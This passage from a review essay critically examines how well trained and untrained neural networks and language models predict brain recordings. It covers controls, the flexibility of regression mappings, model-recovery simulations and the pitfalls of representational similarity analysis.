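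That study used representational similarity analysis, which checks whether pairs of images with similar network activations also produce similar brain responses. This method fits no weights, so a flexible regression can't explain the advantage. But the untrained network's correlation with V1 was 0.053, a poor match in absolute terms.

Comparisons of trained networks, however, seem to show that training affects brain prediction more than architecture does. *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues) compared 72 networks on human fMRI data. Even the absence of convolution had very little effect on the scores, while the training task had clear effects. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) later compared 224 networks and found that the training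 images had the largest and most consistent effect.

These results are compatible with Kazemian's. Convolution gives a network local features from the start, and a transformer can learn them from images, so a large difference before training may nearly disappear afterwards. Conwell and colleagues also found that many networks scored about equally well despite clearly different representations, and suggested that the usual methods for linking models to brains may be too flexible.

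### An untrained network as a model of the language system

In *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) measured how well each combination of components from an untrained transformer block predicted brain responses to language. The last token's vector alone scored close to zero. Adding attention, which mixes information from different tokens, raised the score considerably, and using more attention heads, which mix the tokens in different ways, raised it further. A plain average over the tokens did nearly as well.

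Their final model, SUMA, passes the text through the same random attention layer twice. They then select the 4,096 units that respond most strongly to sentences compared with strings of nonwords, and fit the linear map from those units. The table gives the raw correlations for SUMA, untrained GPT2-XL, and six trained models from the GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 families.

| Material | Six trained models | Untrained GPT2-XL | SUMA |
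|---|---|---|---|
| Short passages (fMRI) | 0.32–0.41 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Stories (fMRI) | 0.01–0.10 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Eight-word sentences (ECoG) | 0.22–0.30 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Harry Potter chapter (fMRI) | 0.02–0.11 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 separate sentences (fMRI) | 0.29–0.37 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

AlKhamissi and colleagues propose that the human language system may likewise be a simple, generic encoder that provides features for a separate decoder, which has to learn. They support this with two further results. SUMA, like the brain's language regions, responds most strongly to sentences and least to lists of nonwords. One transformer block trained on top of SUMA also predicted text much better than the same block without SUMA (a perplexity of 22 against 60, where lower is better).

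The brain scores are weaker support than they look. SUMA's 0.44 on the stories is more than twice the noise ceiling of 0.20 that Schrimpf's group estimated for that dataset. AlKhamissi and colleagues think such ceilings are too low, because researchers estimate them by predicting one noisy recording from others. But a model can also exceed this kind of ceiling by using slow changes in one participant's signal that are absent from other participants' recordings. A mixture of all the tokens so far changes slowly during a story, much like OASM's features. SUMA beats the trained models on all the connected texts and falls behind them only on the separate sentences, which have no surrounding text, as one would expect if timing explained much of the score.

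AlKhamissi and colleagues found in controls that sentence length and position predicted only a small part of the responses to the passages. They also report that on the eight-word sentences, untrained models scored well even when given a random sequence of tokens instead of the sentence.

The response to nonwords may partly come from the tokenizer, which splits rare words into more pieces than common ones. SUMA no longer matched the brain's pattern when each word was a single token, or when the researchers chose units at random. Combined with a small trained decoder, SUMA set a record for predicting how long people take to read each word, but the untrained encoder contributed very little to this. The correlation was 0.453 with SUMA and 0.442 without it, compared with 0.318 for trained GPT2-XL.

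In the group's 2025 study, which held out whole topics or stories, untrained models no longer outperformed trained ones. Among six untrained architectures, AlKhamissi and colleagues again found that those combining several tokens did better than those using only the last, and that simply averaging the tokens was enough to gain an advantage. Adding a fixed vector for each position also worked better than rotary encoding, a different way to represent word order. They attribute the better performance to the integration of context, though sentence length and position could also explain it.

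### Brain-like architecture or an easy target

A high score from an untrained network could mean that its architecture resembles the brain in some important way. Wang and Ponce (2025), in *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, favour this reading of Kazemian's results and write that structure alone can help explain the match. Alternatively, the target may be easy to predict. If much of a brain response varies with sentence length or local contrast, any network that preserves those properties will predict it, whether or not it works like a brain.

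Variance partitioning can test this. Untrained GPT2-XL explained no significant variance beyond sentence length and position, which favours the easy-target reading for the three datasets in the re-analysis. Image studies need an equivalent baseline of local contrast, edge orientation and similar features. An architecture that resembled early visual cortex only in detecting local contrast would explain no variance beyond that baseline.

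Changing one part of the architecture while keeping the width fixed gives more specific evidence. Kazemian's test with scrambled pixels shows that locality matters, which supports the architecture. However, natural images have local structure, so a network that uses it should have an advantage on many targets, including ones unrelated to the brain. If convolutional networks were just as far ahead when predicting the number of objects in a picture, for example, their lead on brain data would be weak evidence about the brain.

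Results conflict on whether the distribution of the random weights matters too. According to Ware, when Hosseini and colleagues redrew the weights in the first block of an untrained GPT-2 from a simple normal distribution, the model no longer predicted brain responses above chance. They suggested that engineers have gradually selected initial settings that suit language. When Ware tried to reproduce the result, nine networks with redrawn weights still predicted the responses to the passages.

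An untrained network may also score well because its architecture was chosen using brain data. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes an evolutionary search for convolutional architectures that match brain data. The winning networks had random weights but scored above networks trained to classify images. Because the search selected architectures using brain data, the result can't show that an architecture chosen for other reasons would be brain-like. AlKhamissi and colleagues similarly used three of their five datasets to design SUMA. On the two they held out, SUMA had the best score for the Harry Potter chapter but did poorly on the separate sentences.

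The evidence that architecture helps untrained networks predict brain activity is currently strongest for early visual cortex, where convolutional networks did well in several studies and the controls suggest that a specific property is responsible.

### The untrained network as a baseline

An untrained network is a useful baseline because it shares the trained network's architecture, number of units and input. For a fair comparison, both networks need the same stimuli, data split and method of choosing the penalty and the best layer. A single set of random weights may predict unusually well or badly, so researchers should use several. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, a 2026 study, used five sets for each of four architectures.

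Batch normalisation layers also need care because they rescale activations using statistics collected during training, which an untrained network lacks. The V1 study therefore collected these statistics for its untrained network without changing the weights. The untrained network kept its advantage over the trained one with all five sets of weights.

If the trained network scores 0.30 and the untrained one 0.20, something that changed in training improved the prediction, but the gain doesn't identify what. The network may have learned the concept, or it may have learned word frequency or acquired a higher effective dimensionality. Passi (2025) found that brief training on a fairly small set of unlabelled images strongly improved a convolutional network's predictions of visual cortex, so a network can outperform its untrained version without being taught object categories.

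AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed networks through training and found that brain scores stayed near the untrained level for about the first 128 million tokens, rose sharply to a peak at around 8 billion, and then levelled off. Scores on grammar tests followed this curve more closely than scores on tests of world knowledge and reasoning, which continued to improve. The gain in brain scores is therefore unlikely to come from knowledge acquired late in training. But many properties of a network change early in training, so the timing doesn't show that learning grammar caused the gain.

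A high baseline also doesn't show that the trained network lacks the concept. An untrained network might reach 94% on part-of-speech tags because the probe memorises words, while a trained network reaches 97% because its activations group words by grammatical role. The 3-point gain would greatly understate the difference between the networks. Zhang and Bowman revealed such a difference by giving the probes less training data.

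Two networks with similar brain scores may also predict different parts of the brain. Pasquiou et al., in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, compared trained and untrained models on fMRI recordings of people listening to an audiobook of *The Little Prince*. According to Ware's summary, they selected the 10% of voxels that each untrained model predicted best and the 10% where training improved predictions most. The first set overlapped by 79% across three architectures and the second by 75%, but the two shared regions overlapped each other by only 18%. A whole-brain average would have hidden this difference, because it mixes regions that an untrained network already predicts with regions where training improves the predictions.

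## Brain-prediction results under stricter controls

In the three datasets behind the 2021 result, sentence length, position and timing can account for most of what a language model predicts about brain responses. Other studies have recorded more data per person, tested their mappings on entirely new stories, or compared models that differ in only one respect. Most of them still find that language models predict brain responses, but each fails to rule out some simpler explanation.

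### Longer recordings and unseen stories

Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, used recordings of three people who each listened to 20 hours of podcast stories, giving about 33,000 time points per voxel. They tested their linear maps on three stories left out of training. Each story had its own scan, so no test response came within seconds of a training response. They also removed slow drift from the signal and discarded an extra 80 seconds of each test response to avoid an fMRI artefact. Even so, the predictions came close to the noise ceiling in some areas, including higher auditory cortex, and the leak that inflated the 2021 scores can't explain this result.

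The scores rose by about 15% between a model with 125 million parameters and one with 30 billion, then levelled off. Antonello and colleagues suspect that the regression caused the plateau. It uses four delayed copies of each activation, so the 30-billion-parameter model, with 7,168 units per layer, requires 28,672 weights per voxel. The next larger model has 9,216 units per layer and requires 36,864 weights, which is more than the number of time points. Adding brain data raised the scores far more than enlarging the model did. With ten times as many training stories, the smallest model's score rose by 122%.

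According to the paper's introduction, if an encoding model predicts responses to many new stimuli, "then that model must use similar representations to the brain". Accurate prediction on held-out stories doesn't justify this inference, because responses to a new story still vary with the rate of speech and the meanings of single words, and a language model's activations contain information about both. The scaling comparison doesn't subtract the performance of a baseline that uses only such features.

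It also leaves open whether larger models score higher only because they give the regression more features. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, review 25 fMRI studies and describe a direct test by Lin and colleagues, who compared trained models with untrained ones of the same architecture and size. When they counted only the trained model's improvement over the untrained one, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) similarly found that model size didn't reliably predict brain scores once they held the number of features constant. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* takes the opposite view, as its title indicates. Given these results, a larger model's higher score is weak evidence that the model is more brain-like.

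AlKhamissi and colleagues found that brain scores rose during training. This is better evidence because a network's architecture and number of units stay the same throughout, but it doesn't show which change in the model raised the scores.

Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, recorded 102 participants for two hours each with fMRI and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head and can follow activity from one word to the next. The material was 400 isolated sentences. These are less natural than a story, but they have no surrounding passage, so a topic shared with the previous sentence can't help a map predict brain activity. The similarity between models and brains depended mainly on how well a model predicted words from their context.

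This link disappeared when Hadidi and colleagues compared context-using models on the three older datasets. With 102 participants, the link is unlikely to come from a few unusual people. But models that predict words better also tend to represent grammar and meaning better, so the correlation can't show that prediction itself makes a model resemble the brain. A word's position in its sentence also remains a possible confound.

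### New words and new participants

A map can predict brain responses to a new story by reproducing the responses to the same words in the training stories. Goldstein, Grinstein-Dabush and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language*, ruled this out by testing on words that never occurred in the training set. Three patients with electrodes over the inferior frontal gyrus, a region involved in language, listened to a 30-minute podcast. The map predicted responses to the unseen words, and its predictions were better with a language model's context-dependent activations than with static word vectors.

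A lookup table of words, like the one a probe learns in a control task, would fail on words held out of training. But a held-out word may still resemble the training words in frequency or part of speech. Its activations also contain information about the surrounding words, which may have been in the training set. Holding out words therefore works best alongside holding out whole stretches of the recording.

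Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, fitted a GPT-based encoding model to the strength of the language network's response to 1,000 separate sentences. They then used the model to find new sentences that should produce especially strong or weak responses, and showed these to new participants. The responses went up and down as predicted.

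This is a demanding test because a model can predict responses accurately without being able to control them, as the work on generating images for visual neurons showed. Neither leakage between neighbouring sentences nor the peculiarities of one participant's brain could produce the result. But the model predicted only how strongly the brain's language network responds overall, which a model can get right without matching the pattern of activity. Tuckute and colleagues also found that surprisal (how unexpected the words are) and well-formedness largely determined the strength of the response, so a much simpler model using just those two properties might have picked similar sentences.

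### Separating word meanings, next-word prediction and everything else

In *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, Merlin and Toneva (2022) asked whether GPT-2's match with the brain goes beyond single words and next-word prediction. Eight people had read a chapter of *Harry Potter* in the scanner, one word every half second. Merlin and Toneva tested each map on a held-out quarter of the chapter.

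They compared brain scores for four versions of the model:

1. the original GPT-2, reading the normal text;
2. the same model, reading the text with the words scrambled within each window of 20;
3. a GPT-2 trained further on other parts of the chapter, reading the normal text;
4. that further-trained model, reading the scrambled text.

Scrambling keeps the same words, so any fall in the brain score should come from lost next-word prediction or from lost information about how words combine. To separate these two, Merlin and Toneva stopped the extra training at a point where scrambling harmed next-word prediction equally in the original and further-trained models. Suppose scrambling lowers the original model's brain score by 0.03, from 0.10 to 0.07, and the further-trained model's by 0.04, from 0.12 to 0.08. The words and the loss in next-word prediction are the same for both models, so the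 extra 0.01 must have another source.

They found such a remainder in two language regions, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus, and suggest that it reflects the meaning of word combinations. Word rate is also an unlikely explanation, because the words appeared at a constant rate and scrambling did not change their number.

The subtraction depends on two assumptions. First, brain scores must change in proportion to next-word prediction, so that equal losses in prediction cause equal losses in brain score. Merlin and Toneva cite the 2021 study for this and a correlation of 0.61 in their own data. The link reported in 2021 has not held up well, and with a correlation of 0.61 the relationship could easily be nonlinear. Second, scrambling must leave the representation of single words intact. Scrambling doesn't change the words in the input, but GPT-2 computes each word's activations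 from the preceding words, and scrambled text may change those activations in ways that have little to do with grammar. The remainder after subtraction also shrank in larger models, perhaps because one chapter is too little text to change them much.

### Models trained on proteins

An untrained network shows how well a transformer can predict brain responses without learning anything. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2025) instead tested three transformers that had learned to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, just as BERT learns to fill in missing words. On the 243 sentences from the smaller passage experiment, their brain scores, as a share of the noise ceiling, were 0.03 or less, while the weakest text-trained model reached 0.23.

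This suggests that training a transformer to fill in gaps is probably not enough to make it predict the brain. It doesn't show that learning language made the difference, because the protein models may have received very little of the sentences' content. Their vocabularies consist of about 30 symbols, mostly letters for amino acids, and Parra doesn't explain how the English text was converted into them. If most words became "unknown" symbols, the activations would carry little information about the input, whatever the model had learned. The study doesn't include an untrained language model with an English vocabulary, which would have been a useful third comparison.

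Two other parts of the study support less than Parra concludes. Scores barely changed when Parra compressed the brain recordings to 50 principal components, which Parra takes as evidence against an artefact of high dimensionality. But the worry is about the model's high-dimensional activations, and the regression could still combine all of the model's features. Parra also found that removing word-order information from text-trained models lowered the correlation by up to 0.4, and takes this as a sign that linguistic structure matters. But if position and length drive much of the score, removing position information should also lower it. Parra used five 80/20 splits and doesn't mention keeping passages together, so timing may also have contributed.

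### Brain activity before a word begins

The most direct argument that brains and language models work alike is that both predict the next word. In 2022, Goldstein and colleagues reported such predictions in ECoG recordings. They used each word's vector to predict brain activity recorded before the word began. This worked up to two seconds in advance, and better for words that were easy to guess. They concluded that the brain had activated the word's representation early.

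*Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, by Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, shows that dependencies between neighbouring words can produce both effects. Because "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock", a regression can use the vector for "Holmes" to predict the brain's response to "Sherlock", which occurs before "Holmes" begins. This can happen even if the brain only responds to each word as it arrives.

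They first reproduced both effects in MEG recordings of three people, who each listened to about ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. Before a word began, predictions of brain activity were 17% to 46% better for easily guessed words, depending on the participant. Then they replaced the brain data that the regression had to predict, using the static vector of the word being spoken at each moment in one test and the sound of the speech in the other. Neither the vectors nor the sound can predict anything, but both effects appeared in both tests, and also with the podcast from the original study.

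The usual corrections did not eliminate the effect in the sound. One, which Goldstein's team had used, removes repeated word pairs. A stricter one subtracts from each word's vector everything that a linear map can predict from the previous word. In "You know my methods", for example, it removes from the vector for "know" whatever "You" predicts. The corrected vectors no longer predicted earlier word vectors, but they still predicted earlier sounds. As long as a vector identifies its word, the regression can learn which sounds usually come before that word.

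A second MEG dataset, with 27 participants, used computer-generated speech. In this dataset, neither the sound nor the brain data showed the advantage for easily guessed words. This suggests that the brain result reflects the stimulus, although the dataset had less than a tenth as much data per person.

The study shows that pre-word brain activity identified by this method is not good evidence of prediction. The brain may still make predictions, and Schönmann and colleagues point to a large body of other evidence that it does, such as longer reading times for unexpected words. As a test for prediction, they suggest requiring results from the brain data to exceed what the stimulus alone could produce. Their MEG data didn't meet this standard, but less noisy recordings might. The criticism largely doesn't apply to the other studies' predictions of brain responses *after* a word begins.

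### Jia's four gates

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, May 2026) set the strictest standard so far, requiring a model to pass four tests, which Jia calls gates. The study re-analysed three datasets of brain recordings from people following natural speech: Brain Treebank (electrodes inside the skull, during films), Podcast ECoG and MEG-MASC. It used six fairly small language models, including three from the GPT-2 family.

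| Gate | What the model must do | Favourable results before the full test | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Predict held-out responses better than simple features and better than every control | 196 of 414 beat the simple features | 0 |
| Relational | Match the brain's own pattern of similarities between recording sites better than every control | 1,224 of 2,304 had a positive match | 0 |
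| Mechanism stripping | Lose most accuracy on the matching brain signal when one feature, such as surprisal, is removed | 2,710 of 4,320 lost accuracy | 0 |
| Reliability | Come close enough to the agreement between brain recordings | 809 of 2,304 reached a quarter of that level | 0 |

The eight main controls included random features with the same number of dimensions or the same autocorrelation as the real ones, real activations shifted in time, and activations for text with the words in the wrong order. Jia combined the results into 146 final comparisons. None passed any gate, and Jia classified them all as explained by controls.

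Scores that are high before the controls but not after them are a good reason to distrust raw scores. But the rule would also reject many real effects. If a language model is truly better than each of eight controls by one standard deviation of the noise, and the noise is independent, it would beat any given control 76% of the time but all eight only about 36% of the time. Requiring a model to pass several gates would reject even more real effects. A model with an 80% chance of passing each of four independent gates would pass them all 41% of the time. The full rule also requires the effect to survive the controls and replicate across recordings. If these two conditions are also independent and each is met 80% of the time, the model would meet all six requirements 26% of the time.

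When Jia tried a milder rule that compares the model with the average of the three strongest controls, 25 of the 414 predictive comparisons and 435 of the 2,304 relational ones passed, but still no model passed everything. The gates aren't independent evidence. All 4,320 stripping results failed automatically because no model had passed the predictive gate.

Jia included positive controls to check whether the method detects a signal that is present. A simulated signal passed all four gates, but its prediction score was 0.99, far above anything in real recordings. Jia also replaced the language model with one brain recording and compared that recording with another. The comparison passed the relational gate in Brain Treebank but not in Podcast ECoG, which also failed a basic test for responses to the start of a word. So the method can detect strong signals, but these checks don't show that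 it would detect weak ones.

The real models predicted little in the analyses behind the stripping gate, with average scores of 0.021 in Brain Treebank, −0.0001 in MEG-MASC and −0.014 in Podcast ECoG. "Explained by controls" is a misleading label for a model that predicted nothing. This analysis mostly failed to predict the recordings, whereas other analyses have succeeded with similar data.

The 146 comparisons also come from very few independent recordings. MEG-MASC supplied 134 of the comparisons and began with 84 recording sessions from 11 people. Jia then required matching brain data, model features and controls at every stage. This left only one independent unit per dataset for the language-model results, so the confidence intervals shrink to single points. Jia reports this as a limit on coverage and restricts the conclusion to the models and data tested.

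### A second analysis of the same datasets

In June 2026, Jia published another analysis of the same three datasets, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*. It used eight models and assessed each level of evidence separately. This time, 67 of 432 comparisons passed a predictive test that included the controls.

The 432 comparisons came from Brain Treebank and Podcast ECoG, which had supplied only 12 of the 146 in May. The new analysis also kept many more recordings, with 10, 11 and 8 participants for the prediction results. Much of the difference between the two papers therefore probably comes from which data remained after filtering and how many tests a model had to pass at once.

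The positive result is also limited. When Jia averaged within participants, the advantage over controls appeared in only some places. The comparisons share models, layers and participants, so the 67 successes amount to far fewer than 67 independent findings. Results at the higher levels changed little from May. The models' patterns across recording sites still matched the brain's less well than the best controls did, and the effect of removing a particular feature wasn't specific enough. Together, the two papers support the claim that language models sometimes predict brain activity better than matched controls do, but not the claim that the models share the brain's organisation.

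### Training a model to predict the brain badly

Most of the studies so far measure how well an existing model predicts the brain. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, instead trained versions of BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model to predict fMRI responses badly while still predicting words well. During training, an extra output learned to predict the brain responses from the activations, while the network was adjusted to make that prediction worse, which pushed it to discard whatever information helped. A comparison model went through the same training with the brain scans in shuffled order, so it had nothing consistent to discard.

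Merlin and Toneva then tested both models on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language. The model trained to predict brain activity badly did significantly worse overall. They conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. They also trained models to predict brain activity better, and these beat the comparison model in every setting, though they didn't always beat the original model.

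The overall loss was significant for BERT and Llama, but for GPT-2 it narrowly missed significance on one fMRI dataset (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent on the other, where the training had removed less of the brain-related information. Averaged over all models and datasets, the separate losses in grammar, meaning and other areas were not significant. Merlin and Toneva included only participants for whom the manipulation had worked, which was six of eight for BERT with the *Harry Potter* data. This is sensible for testing the effect of a successful manipulation, but it makes the result less general.

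The experiment shows more than a correlation between two scores, because removing the information that predicts brain activity also removes information that helps with language tasks. The two kinds of information therefore overlap. The comparison model rules out extra training on the same text as the cause of the loss.

The information shared by the network and the brain could still be simple. The training removes anything that predicts brain responses, including sentence length, word frequency and part of speech, and the test collection includes tasks on sentence length and part of speech. A model that has lost information about sentence length will do worse on tasks that test it, whether or not the model ever represented language as people do. The shuffled scans don't control for this, because they give the network no real information to remove. A better comparison would remove an equally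 predictable signal unrelated to the brain, such as the number of letters in each word, and check whether performance drops less.

The tests also rely on probes trained on the models' activations. A lower score means that the information is harder to decode with a probe, but the model may still use language as well as before. The two models predicted words about equally well on the text from the fMRI experiments, so whatever the training removed seems to have contributed little to word prediction, the task the model originally learned.

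## When a linear map makes different models look alike

Studies that compare models usually fit a separate map for each model and rank the models by how well the maps predict the same brain data. Each score therefore depends on both the model and its map. If fitting the map can undo a model's differences from the brain, models that organise their inputs very differently may get nearly the same score.

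### How a map changes which things are similar

In a simple example, a network has two units. The first is 0 for red things and 1 for green things, and the second is 0 for apples and 1 for cars. A red apple is at (0, 0), a green apple at (1, 0) and a red car at (0, 1). The odd one out is the item left over after the two closest items are paired. The table gives the distances before any mapping and after three different linear maps.

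| Map | Red apple to green apple | Red apple to red car | Green apple to red car | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | Tie (red car or green apple) |
| Halve the colour unit | 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 | Red car |
| Double the colour unit | 2 | 1 | 2.24 | Green apple |
| Add the two units into one number | 1 | 1 | 0 | Red apple |

Rescaling the colour unit alone can change the answer from the car to the green apple. Rescaling can't make the red apple the answer, because the green apple and the red car differ in both colour and kind and so stay farthest apart. A linear map that mixes the units can make the red apple the answer, so with a free choice of linear map, the same two units can produce all three answers.

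Suppose that the colour unit runs from 0 to 2 in network A and from 0 to 0.5 in network B. Without a fitted map, A groups things by colour and B groups them by kind. If people group them by kind, only B matches people. But a map fitted to people's choices can scale A's colour unit down to a range of 0 to 0.5, and the two networks then give identical answers.

The same happens in encoding models. If a voxel's response drops by 3 from red to green, the regression gives the colour unit a weight of −1.5 in A and −6 in B, and the predictions are the same. Ordinary least squares can't distinguish two networks if their activations are related by an invertible linear map. Ridge regression can, but only because it penalizes larger weights more.

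### Simulating experiments in which the true model is known

With real data, nobody knows which model is right, so a researcher can't check whether the best-scoring model is also the most accurate. Model recovery avoids this problem by generating data from a known model and testing whether the analysis identifies that model. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) did this for 20 vision networks, including convolutional networks and transformers trained to classify images, match images with captions, or find structure in unlabelled images.

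Their human data came from a large online experiment. Participants saw three photographs, drawn from a set of 1,854 objects, and chose the odd one out. Avitan and Golan fitted each network to about 4.5 million of these choices. They multiplied the activations of its last layer (before any output labels) by a matrix $W$ and took the inner product of two images' mapped activations as their similarity $S$. The probability that image $a$ is the odd one out among $a$, $b$ and $c$ is then

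$$p(a) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T} + e^{S_{ac}/T} + e^{S_{bc}/T}}.$$

The more similar $b$ and $c$ are, the more likely the model is to choose $a$. A higher temperature $T$ makes the choices more random. If $S_{bc}$ is 2 and the other two similarities are 1, the model chooses $a$ 58% of the time at $T = 1$ and 45% at $T = 2$.

They compared several levels of flexibility. The table shows how accurately each level predicted human choices about new images, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

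| Matrix $W$ | What it can do | Weights for a layer of 1,024 units | Average accuracy of the 20 networks | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0 | 43.2% | 36.9%, 53.7% |
| Diagonal | Rescale each unit | 1,024 | 49.4% | 39.9%, 55.8% |
| Rectangular | Mix the units into 30 new features | 30,720 | 55.7% | 51.2%, 59.4% |
| Full | Mix the units into as many new features as there were units | 1,048,576 | 55.5% | 50.7%, 59.6% |

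Fitting raised the scores and roughly halved the gap between the best and worst networks. It also changed the order of the top networks. Without fitting, a transformer trained to classify images, ViT-L/16, was almost 6 points ahead of CLIP ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on images and captions. After fitting a full matrix, CLIP ResNet-50 was ahead by 0.3 points, and no network was significantly better than all the others.

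To find out whether such a ranking can be trusted, Avitan and Golan ran the following simulation:

1. Fit a full matrix for one network to the human choices, and adjust $T$ so that its simulated choices are as variable as people's. In a separate set of 1,000 triplets, a participant agreed with the majority of the others 67.8% of the time.
2. Use this fitted network to generate choices for new, random triplets of images.
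3. Fit all 20 networks from scratch to the simulated choices, including the one that produced them.
4. Test each network on triplets of images left out of the fitting, and check whether the generating network has the highest accuracy.

They repeated this 30 times with each network as the generator, giving 600 simulations at each of 18 dataset sizes. Picking a network at random would be right 5% of the time. Recovery was below 20% with a few thousand training triplets, below 50% with 100,000 (a typical size for a smaller experiment), and below 80% even with 4.2 million.

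The networks differ in the number of units and therefore in the number of weights in $W$. To test whether this caused the errors, Avitan and Golan reduced every network to its 500 strongest principal components, but recovery didn't improve. When they added ten more networks, recovery levelled off near 70%. They then checked only whether the winning network belonged to the right broad group. It had the right type of training (with labels, without labels, or with captions) in just over 70% of cases. The analysis distinguished convolutional networks from transformers about as well, although that question has only two possible answers.

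Less flexible maps made the generating network easier to recover but predicted human choices less well. A researcher who selects the method by its accuracy on human data would therefore choose a very flexible map, which is one of the worst for telling the networks apart.

### Why the wrong network wins

The errors followed a pattern. CLIP ResNet-50 often ranked first on data that other networks had generated, while four of the 20 networks had an average rank below second on their own data. To look for the causes, Avitan and Golan regressed the gap in accuracy between the generating network and each competing network on properties of both.

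One cause was the change in geometry from fitting, measured by comparing the distances between all pairs of images before and after the mapping. A network was harder to recover if fitting it to human choices had changed its geometry a lot, and a rival was more likely to be wrongly chosen if its own geometry had changed little. On a scale where 0 means no change, the value was 0.17 for CLIP ResNet-50 and 0.62 for Inception-ResNet-v2, one of the networks that the analysis often failed to recover.

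A likely reason is that the network that generated the choices has to relearn its map from noisy data. The penalty in the regression pulls $W$ toward a matrix that leaves the geometry unchanged, so a network that needs a large change is at a disadvantage even on choices it generated. A network that already resembles people needs only small adjustments to imitate whichever human-fitted network produced the choices.

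The other cause was the effective dimensionality of the generating network after fitting. Networks whose mapped activations varied along many directions were harder to recover. The evidence for this is weaker, because the effect was no longer significant when Avitan and Golan used a different measure of dimensionality, while the effect of the change in geometry remained.

The recovery rates depend on which networks are compared, and a set of very different networks would give higher rates. Avitan and Golan also warn that the problem could be more or less severe with brain recordings, which consist of many continuous measurements instead of one choice per trial. But the simulation is easier than real research in one way, because the true model is always among the candidates, while no network in a real comparison works exactly like a brain.

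### Recovering a network from its own activations

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, ran a test closer to brain prediction. Trained networks with very different architectures had scored nearly the same on monkey recordings, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 in V2, V4 and IT. The architectures could be equally good models of the brain, or the method could be unable to distinguish them. To find out, Han and colleagues replaced the brain with a network whose architecture they knew.

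The researchers recorded 3,000 units from each layer of a target network while it processed 3,200 images of objects, then used ridge regression to predict the activations of those units from the activations of six candidate networks. One candidate had the same architecture as the target but had usually started training from different random weights. The target's activations contained no measurement noise, which made them much easier to predict than real brain recordings.

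The right architecture had the highest score for most layers, but a wrong one did for several layers of three of the targets. In one such case, CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections, scored highest when the target was ResNet18, whose connections only run forward. A neuroscientist who got this result from a brain region would wrongly conclude that the region uses feedback.

Han and colleagues also compared broader categories of architecture, using 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers to predict three target networks. None of the predicting networks had exactly the target's architecture. For six layers of one convolutional target, ResNet34, regression scores didn't differ significantly between the two groups. Researchers who use brain scores to argue that the brain does something like a transformer's attention need regression to distinguish transformers from convolutional networks,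 which it often fails to do even without noise.

Photographs and images of objects separated the architectures better than the textures that are standard for V1 and V2. However, the texture set was much smaller than the others, which may explain part of the difference.

AlexNet predicted the monkey recordings about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet trained from different random weights. Because the second network is nearly a copy of the first, this result leaves little room for a better model of the brain to score higher.

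### Comparing similarity matrices without fitting

If fitted weights erase differences between networks, one remedy is representational similarity analysis, which requires no fitting and was used in the V1 study of untrained networks. For each system, the distances between responses to every pair of stimuli form a matrix, and the score is the correlation between the two systems' matrices. Rotating the activations or changing their overall scale doesn't affect the score, but stretching one direction relative to another can. In the apple example, the distances after doubling the colour unit (2, 1 and 2.24) and after halving it (0.5, 1 and 1.12) correlate at −0.16, although regression could make the two versions look like the same network.

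Han and colleagues tested a related measure, centered kernel alignment, which also has no fitted weights. It gave the right architecture the highest score in every test, though some wrong ones came close. But a comparison without fitted weights can't correct for harmless differences, such as the proportions in which a voxel mixes signals from many neurons. It can also give a high score to systems that respond to quite different things.

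In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced such a false match. They trained one image-recognition network on ordinary photographs in ten categories. They trained a second on the same photographs with a single pixel added to each, in a position that indicated the category. The second network learned to rely on this pixel alone. It classified images perfectly with the pixel and at close to chance without it.

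They chose the ten positions so that two categories' pixels were close together if the first network represented the categories as similar, and far apart if it represented them as different. On images with these pixels, the second network's similarity matrix matched the first network's about as well as another normally trained network's would. When the positions were unrelated to the first network's distances, the match was much worse.

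The same thing happened with recordings from monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex. A network that relied on a small patch in each image matched them as well as a network trained normally on a large set of photographs. The monkeys had seen the images without any patches, so the network and the monkeys can't have been using the same feature.

Real photographs don't contain pixels placed to match a monkey's brain, so these experiments prove only that a false match is possible. Dujmović and colleagues argue that it is also likely, because categories form hierarchies. Cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles a ship, so a system that uses only shape and another that uses only texture may have similar matrices. In another experiment, they placed the pixels according to such a hierarchy, in one part of the image for animate things and in another for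 inanimate things. They report that this can also produce misleadingly high scores.

The score also depends on which stimuli the researcher picks. In a simulation with two known mathematical transformations, the correlation was high for one set of animals and vehicles and low for another. A sensible precaution is to choose stimuli that break the usual links between features, such as objects with the shape of one category and the texture of another, and check whether the match remains.

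### Matching unit to unit

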